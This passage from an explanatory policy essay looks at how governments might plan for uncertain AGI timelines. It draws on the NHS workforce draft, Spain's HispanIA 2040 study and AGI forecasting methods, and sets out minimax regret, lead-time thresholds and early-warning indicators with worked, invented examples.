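Part of that would come from treating more people outside hospital and changing the mix of skills in each team, so AI doesn't have to supply it all. The 47 minutes saved in the London pilot are about 7 to 10% of an 8- to 12-hour shift. If all staff saved that much, existing AI would cover the low end of the range. But porters, cleaners and many nurses spend less time on notes than emergency doctors do, so the average saving would be smaller. The high end would need AI that takes over much more than paperwork, or reforms that work unusually well.

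A final NHS plan could include a timing assumption, for example that AI must save 5% of all staff time by 2030 and 10% by 2035, and that the NHS will train more people if AI misses those targets. Officials could then check the assumption each year without having to agree on when AGI will arrive.

GPs are an exception to the cuts. Pulse's *NHS workforce plan must ensure GP numbers rise at faster rate* reports that the draft raises the 2023 plan's figure for GPs by 23%, and puts the possible need in 2035 at as many as "49,000 more GPs". The 49,000 is almost certainly the total, because an increase of that size would mean the 2023 plan had added about 40,000 GPs, when it projected growth of only 4% in fully qualified GPs. The draft therefore relies on AI to hold down staff numbers while planning for more GPs, which our student might become.

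More training places alone may not fill those posts. The Health Foundation, a think tank, wants the plan to improve retention as well as recruitment. The number of working GPs also depends on budgets, not only on medical need and technology. GPs commenting on Pulse's article complained that there were already no jobs in general practice, though a few comments are weak evidence about the whole country.

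### The objections from doctors and nurses

The BMA, the doctors' union, criticised the draft in *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026). According to pharmaphorum, Amit Kochhar, who leads the union's work on staffing, argued that a chatbot can't look after a patient, and that even if it could, the NHS's record with new technology gave little hope that relying on AI would work.

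The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if AI improved rapidly. Better models may soon make the first one out of date for some kinds of care, such as advice on a minor rash, but they won't by themselves replace a hospital's old computers or retrain its staff. The state of hospital systems supports Kochhar. EMJ's *2026*, an article on changes at NHS England, cites an estimate that 70% of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, would meet the core standard for digital systems by March 2026, leaving about 30% below it.

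In June, unions and professional bodies representing more than a million NHS staff asked Murray to halt work on the plan. They argued that it overstated the benefits of AI without enough evidence or safeguards, according to the RCN's *NHS workforce plan 'must be paused'* (2026), a press release from the nurses' union. These organisations have an interest in higher staff numbers, but their request for evidence is reasonable. So is the draft's complaint that a 50% rise in the number of doctors over a decade hadn't improved patients' access to care, which suggests that relying on more hiring is also a risk.

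The King's Fund, a health policy charity, recommends flexibility and making the best use of existing staff. This suits an uncertain AI timeline, because retraining a nurse or pharmacist is quicker than educating a new one. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin". That aim implies AI that helps staff, but the leaked draft also predicts that AI will replace some of them, which would need a different training plan.

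### Spain's estimates from existing tools

The health proposals in *HispanIA 2040*, Spain's long-range study of AI, are based on the expectation that AGI will not arrive in the period it covers, the opposite of the British deep dive's assumption. The Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia counted only uses of AI that researchers had already evaluated. It estimates that AI could free primary-care staff from up to five consultations a day, mainly by reducing administrative work, and shorten waits for specialists by 22 days.

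For a family doctor who sees 35 patients a day, five consultations would be about 14% of the workload. That is a large gain from a modest assumption about technology, and it would be especially useful in Spain, where the office expects the working-age population to shrink by 1.5 million by 2040. But five is the upper limit of the estimate, so a health ministry that cut recruitment by 14% on this basis would be treating the best case as the average.

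The Spanish estimates would still apply if AI progress stalled, a case the British department's three scenarios don't cover. They would be of little help if AI could diagnose and treat most common illnesses by 2032, because it could then help doctors with much more than paperwork. A ministry could use the tested savings in its budget and the advanced scenarios to look for decisions it would regret. Spain's figures are the better basis for next year's staffing but a poor one for deciding how many medical students to admit, since those students will work with AI that nobody has yet evaluated.

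### Limits that better AI leaves in place

Even with very capable AI, some parts of medicine can't go much faster. In Take-Off, AI helps discover hundreds of new drugs and clinical trials move at unprecedented speed, yet the Government Office for Science still describes trials as a bottleneck. AI can help choose a promising drug, find suitable patients and write the paperwork, but patients' bodies still take time to respond.

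Suppose AI designs a cancer drug in January 2029 and developers finish the early safety tests in just a year. If regulators want to know whether the drug helps more patients survive for five years, they can't find out before 2035. They could approve it sooner if it shrinks tumours, but that doesn't always mean patients live longer. Health planners who budget for a wave of new cures as soon as AI becomes very capable would therefore probably be several years early.

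According to the Royal College of Physicians (RCP), the professional body for hospital physicians, 36% of physicians consider a lack of regulation a key barrier to using clinical AI. Rules may therefore help adoption as well as slow it, since hospitals may hold back when nobody has told them what is safe. Better AI could also make the rules harder to write. On the middle British path, developers retrain systems fairly regularly, so a regulator would have to decide whether a retrained system is still the product it approved.

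**Liability.** If an AI misses a tumour, the patient needs to know whether to sue the hospital, the GP or the software company. Until liability is clear, hospitals are likely to insist that a doctor approves each decision. A doctor who spends two minutes on each decision can approve 30 an hour, however fast the AI is. Faster checks would raise that limit but can become a formality, as happens in Take-Off. In Transformation Economy, competition from start-ups pushes other businesses to accept the legal risks of AI. NHS hospitals face less of that pressure, so they may adopt the same technology later than banks or law firms.

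On the middle path, robots that can adapt to people and changing surroundings are still rare outside industry in 2030, so nurses would still wash and turn patients and surgeons would still operate. Work in most care homes would change much less than work in a hospital's billing office. A workforce plan that assumed a single date for AI's effects on all staff would be wrong about many of them.

In Augmented Growth, AI has improved public services and people trust it fairly well, but less than they trust other people. The Spanish office asks whether patients would rather learn of a serious illness from an AI or from a professional who can stay with them through it. It argues that society can keep such tasks for people even when AI does them faster. NHS England has made a small choice of this kind by letting patients contact their GP in the usual ways as well as through the new triage tool.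 That protects people who can't or won't use an app, but practices will have to keep staff on the phones, which will reduce the expected savings.

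## Choosing actions when the date is unknown

Ministers have to set medical school admissions and cyber security budgets whether or not forecasters agree on when AGI will arrive. Advisers disagree about whether a probability for each scenario would help them. The British Government Office for Science does not assign likelihoods to its scenarios. The World Economic Forum's council on AGI also prefers preparation to prediction, and recommends scenario planning and "no-regrets" actions. Critics reply that officials who avoid stating probabilities still rely on unstated ones, which nobody can check.

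### How reliable are the forecasts?

The case for using probabilities depends partly on how good AGI forecasts are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models wrote most of the text, while the researchers directed the work and corrected mistakes, including citations of papers that didn't exist. The researchers did not search the literature systematically, so the review may leave out relevant work.

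| Method | Typical result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Even odds by 2047 in a 2023 survey, compared with 2060 a year earlier | Changes in wording can move answers by decades |
| Public forecasting sites | About 2033 on Metaculus in early 2026 | Questions need narrow, checkable tests, which AI may pass early |
| Models based on computing power | About 2050 in the best-known model of 2020, about 2030 with newer data | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude |
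| Extending past trends | AI does week-long projects between late 2026 and the late 2020s | Can't foresee a breakthrough or a plateau |

Wording greatly affected the forecasts in the 2023 survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would fully automate human labour by 2116. Full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not all 69 years.

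Nobody can check the accuracy of AGI forecasts yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. Shorter-term forecasts can be checked, and forecasters have tended to expect too little progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores with the results. Scores on a set of mathematics problems were far higher than most forecasters expected. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' were still too low. Superforecasters' AGI dates may therefore be too late as well, though test scores are much simpler to predict.

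Sarma and colleagues consider growth in computing power, growth in investment and the general shift towards earlier dates the most robust signals. They rate specific dates for AGI and forecasts of its economic effects lowest, although these are what a finance ministry most needs. They also treat agreement between the methods as extra evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and so could all be wrong in the same direction.

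### The case against probabilities

One objection is that the uncertainty is too deep for probabilities to mean much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which they call "pseudo-quantification". The date of AGI is somewhat easier to study than extinction because forecasters can extend measured trends, but AGI will also arrive only once. A weather forecaster who gives a 15% chance of rain can check their record against thousands of past days, while someone who gives AGI a 15% chance by 2030 has no past cases to check against.

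A precise figure can hide this difference, and people may keep using it after the reasons for it have changed. The median estimate in surveys of AI researchers moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. If a ministry had put the 2022 figure in a five-year plan, officials might still have been using it in 2027.

A minister also can't choose a policy from a probability alone. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% chance of some event doesn't show whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a major attack on hospitals by 2030 with and without new software. For general planning they prefer scenarios. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on the odds.

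### The case for probabilities

Defence planners still have to decide how much of the budget to spend on Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues advise them to choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, but calling a scenario "plausible" assumes that its probability is above some unstated level. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must set priorities, and note that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. Governments seem right not to, but mainly because an invasion is so improbable.

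Forecasters who give probabilities can also be held accountable. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can complement scenarios. Hickman works for Metaculus, which has an interest in this conclusion. A statement that AI "may transform office work by 2030" can never be wrong, but if someone gives a 70% chance to each of 50 such developments and only ten happen, others can see that the probabilities were too high.

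Scenario writers who don't give probabilities often use words that imply them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to act on the most challenging scenarios because of their "increasing plausibility". The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios for testing policies and calls non-disruptive scenarios "unlikely". One reader could take that to mean 5% and another 40%. The same think tank, in *The closing window for AI governance*, wants governments to pair scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections".

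Plateau, one of the think tank's five scenarios, was written with information up to April 2025. In it, AI progress has flattened by late 2026 because developers are short of data and investment. Measured progress has instead been rapid, but the think tank gave Plateau no probability, so nobody can tell whether this should count against the think tank's judgement.

Deep uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range rather than no numbers at all. Officials can also use several outside forecasts, with their definitions, without settling on one official probability. They can then check whether the best decision changes from one forecast to the next. If it doesn't, the disagreement about timing doesn't matter for that decision.

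### Minimax regret

Some decision rules, such as minimax regret, don't require probabilities. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best option in that scenario. An official finds the largest regret for each option, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a government can wait, start a staged programme or start a full one. The costs below are invented. Each includes the programme and any damage it fails to prevent, and the number in brackets is the regret.

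| Option | Slowed progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 4 (2) | 10 (6) | 6 |
| Staged programme | 1 (1) | 2 (0) | 6 (2) | 2 |
| Full programme | 4 (4) | 3 (1) | 4 (0) | 4 |

If progress accelerates, the full programme is the best option and costs 4. Waiting costs 10, so its regret is 6. The staged programme is the best choice overall because its regret is never more than 2.

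If the official leaves out the slowed path, the largest regrets become 6 for waiting, 2 for the staged programme and 1 for the full one, so the official would choose the full programme. The costs on the other two paths haven't changed, but leaving out slow progress has the same effect as assuming that it won't happen. Choosing scenarios therefore means making an assumption about timelines, even if nobody writes down a date. The British health department made one when it dropped both slow scenarios.

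Adding a scenario can have the same effect. Suppose the official keeps all three paths and adds superintelligence, with invented costs of 30 for waiting, 20 for the staged programme and 10 for the full one. The staged programme's largest regret rises to 10, while the full programme's stays at 4, so the full programme wins again. It would win even if superintelligence had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, because the rule does not use probabilities.

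The people who choose the scenarios therefore strongly influence the result. The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no ones, which give 512 combinations. One factor was whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. That is a reasonable way to keep a set of scenarios short. But if officials used the set to decide whether to restrict open models, it would bias them towards restriction, because it has no future in which such models are powerful and do little harm.

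Rough probabilities reduce this problem. With the invented costs above, waiting has the lowest average cost only if slowed progress has at least a two-thirds chance. The full programme has a lower average cost than the staged one only if accelerated progress has at least a one-third chance. If both chances are below these levels, the staged programme has the lowest average cost. One official could therefore give accelerated progress a 5% chance and another 30%, and both could still choose the staged programme, as long as they put the chance of slowed progress below two-thirds.

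### Lead time and the cost of waiting a year

A similar threshold helps a government decide whether to start now or next year. Suppose a preparation takes *L* years, and *D* is the loss for each year in which AGI exists and the preparation isn't ready. *F*(*L*) is the probability that AGI arrives within *L* years. Delaying the start by a year then adds an expected loss of about:

*D* × *F*(*L*)

If AGI arrives before the preparation would have been ready, the delay adds one more unprepared year. If AGI arrives long afterwards, the delay does no harm. (It could also arrive during the extra year itself, which adds part of a year's loss, so the formula is slightly too low.)

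The government should start now if this loss is larger than *c*, the saving from waiting a year, which is true when *F*(*L*) is above *c*/*D*. In an invented example, each unprepared year costs £1 billion, and one forecaster puts *F*(*L*) at 0.1 and another at 0.5.

| Saving from waiting a year | *c*/*D* | Forecaster at 0.1 | Forecaster at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | 0.05 | Start now | Start now |
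| £200 million | 0.2 | Wait | Start now |
| £600 million | 0.6 | Wait | Wait |

The two forecasters disagree sharply about AGI, but they would recommend different actions only when *c*/*D* is between 0.1 and 0.5. A minister can therefore ignore their disagreement when a measure is very cheap, or when it is very expensive and has little benefit.

The rule also explains why slow measures should come first. *F*(*L*) rises with *L*, so starting a measure that takes ten years can be urgent even when one that takes ten months can wait. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a similar finding across its research, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it begins.

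A forecast fits the formula only if it concerns the milestone that matters for the measure. For a measure that would be ready in January 2030, Brendan Halstead's forecast gives an *F*(*L*) of 0.6, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives one well below 0.2. But Halstead's forecast is for AI that replaces software engineers, at the fastest feasible pace, and the panel's is for AGI. His milestone is more relevant to protecting bank software, and the panel's is more relevant to pensions.

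The rule leaves out several important things:

- **Learning.** Next year's evidence might show that a project is unnecessary. If a £1 billion project has a 10% chance of turning out that way, waiting is worth up to another £100 million.
- **Obsolescence.** A preparation for the AI of 2026 may not work against the AI of 2030, which is a reason to wait or to build something easy to change.
- **Permanent losses.** Multiplying by years makes sense for unemployment but not for a stolen model or a war, where most of the damage happens at once.
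- **Partial preparation.** Half a retraining scheme helps some people, so losses before the finish date may be smaller than *D*.
- **Reactions.** Starting a weapons programme could make a rival hurry, which would raise *F*(*L*) itself.

People can also disagree about *D* and *c*. Sarma and colleagues set out the usual argument that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much, then give the case against it. Early regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. The usual argument could also justify almost any spending, since every extra safety measure reduces some terrible but unlikely risk.

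Under the rule, a no-regrets action is one for which *c* is zero or negative, so *F*(*L*) doesn't matter. Replacing old hospital software is an example, because the hospital benefits from the first year and loses money by waiting. But officials should check the costs before they use the label. A new licensing system for AI might look like a no-regrets action to a regulator but put a small company out of business.

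### Stress tests, backcasting and early-warning indicators

Officials need estimates of costs and lead times before they can use either rule. A stress test, which runs a policy through each scenario, helps them estimate costs. They can then change the parts of the policy that fail and test it again.

Suppose a government plans 100,000 retraining places a year for office workers from 2028 (the figures are again invented). If AI advances slowly, many places go unfilled. If it advances quickly, two million people lose their jobs within two years, and the scheme would need 20 years to retrain them all. The government could instead fund a small scheme and pay colleges to keep room for a much larger one.

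Backcasting finds the lead time, *L*, by working back from a chosen result. If the goal is that from January 2030 any displaced office worker can start a course within three months, colleges need to begin hiring teachers in January 2029. If parliament first needs a year to pass the law and the ministry then needs a year to agree contracts, work has to start in January 2027, so *L* is three years.

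An early-warning indicator is a measurement that would show which scenario is coming true. It's useful only if it gives more warning than the time still needed to act. If layoffs become visible a year before the peak, a government that has done nothing and needs three years to prepare will be two years late. A government that has already passed the law and agreed the contracts only needs to hire the teachers, so a year is enough. A staged programme takes the slow, cheap steps first and the expensive ones after the signal.

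Sarma and colleagues suggest different signals for different policies. Security measures should respond when AI first shows a dangerous ability, even if no company has released it. Employment policies can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, though they warn that the systems for paying benefits and retraining people take years of legislation and need to exist beforehand. They also list things to monitor:

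- how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems
- how much AI research AI does
- whether AI raises productivity
- how much training runs cost, and whether larger ones still produce better AI
- how well AI performs tasks such as cyber attacks

Their examples of triggers for reviewing a plan include AI completing "multiweek" software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The software trigger already needs clarifying. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science was citing evidence that AI could do some coding tasks that take weeks. Officials could disagree about whether this meets the trigger, since a few tasks may not amount to whole projects. A usable trigger would specify the tasks, the success rate and who decides whether it has been met.

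The reviewers themselves have doubts about "trip wires" that would automatically set off a policy. AI has passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. A trigger that commits ministers to a formal review within, say, 60 days avoids much of this problem, because it leaves the response open but makes the signal hard to ignore.

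Indicators also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues' table of indicators puts AI well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation, but they report in another chapter that a Google model had scored roughly 85% on it by February 2026. Annual monitoring can be too slow. The International AI Safety Report published two updates in late 2025 because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly edition to keep up.

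The most useful data are often inside AI companies. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a company will see it in its records long before economists see it in national statistics. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record these effects in a standard format so that they could later share the data with regulators, but acknowledge that no company has much reason to go first. They also note that existing evidence comes mostly from researchers whose employers benefit from appearing advanced.

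Cyber security may be easier for outsiders to watch. In a July 2026 paper, the World Economic Forum's council suggests that advances in frontier AI could show up there before they do in benchmarks. Attacks leave victims and evidence, so a government doesn't have to rely on what a company chooses to disclose. But AI can be far better at finding software flaws than at managing a project, so a jump in cyber ability is a strong reason to replace a hospital's software early but a much weaker reason to expect office workers to lose their jobs.

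Before paying for any indicator, officials should ask whether it could change a decision. Suppose *c*/*D* is 0.2 and a department puts *F*(*L*) at 0.05. An indicator that could raise this estimate to 0.15 at most is useless for this choice, because the department would still wait. One that could raise it to 0.3 might be worth a lot of money.

### Do these exercises change decisions?

There is little public evidence that foresight exercises change government policy. In RAND's exercises, players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, but real ministers also have voters, budgets and colleagues to consider. The British health department's case study describes how officials used the scenarios but doesn't identify any policy that changed as a result.

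Sarma and colleagues find that decision-makers have long underused forecasts, partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would affect the outcome. They think planning based on forecasts will probably need direction from senior officials, since it seldom develops without that direction. If so, publishing good scenarios will usually not be enough for a foresight unit to get departments to use them.

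Moore's Law is a much better example of a projection that changed decisions. It began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving, and the American semiconductor industry later used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Companies, investors and governments planned around the same pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that companies that didn't keep that pace would fall behind.

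The roadmaps based on Moore's Law had dates and numbers, so each company knew what it had to achieve by when. The British scenarios give departments neither probabilities nor warning signs, so officials can read them without changing what they do. But Moore's Law is also a reason for caution about official dates. If a government announced that it expected AGI in 2029, companies and rival states might try to beat that date, and their efforts could help make the forecast come true.

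Departments could collect better evidence cheaply. Before and after a stress test, officials would write down which option they prefer and how much they would spend on it. A year later, someone would check how the money was spent. RAND's exercises already include part of this, because players revisit their first decisions at the end.
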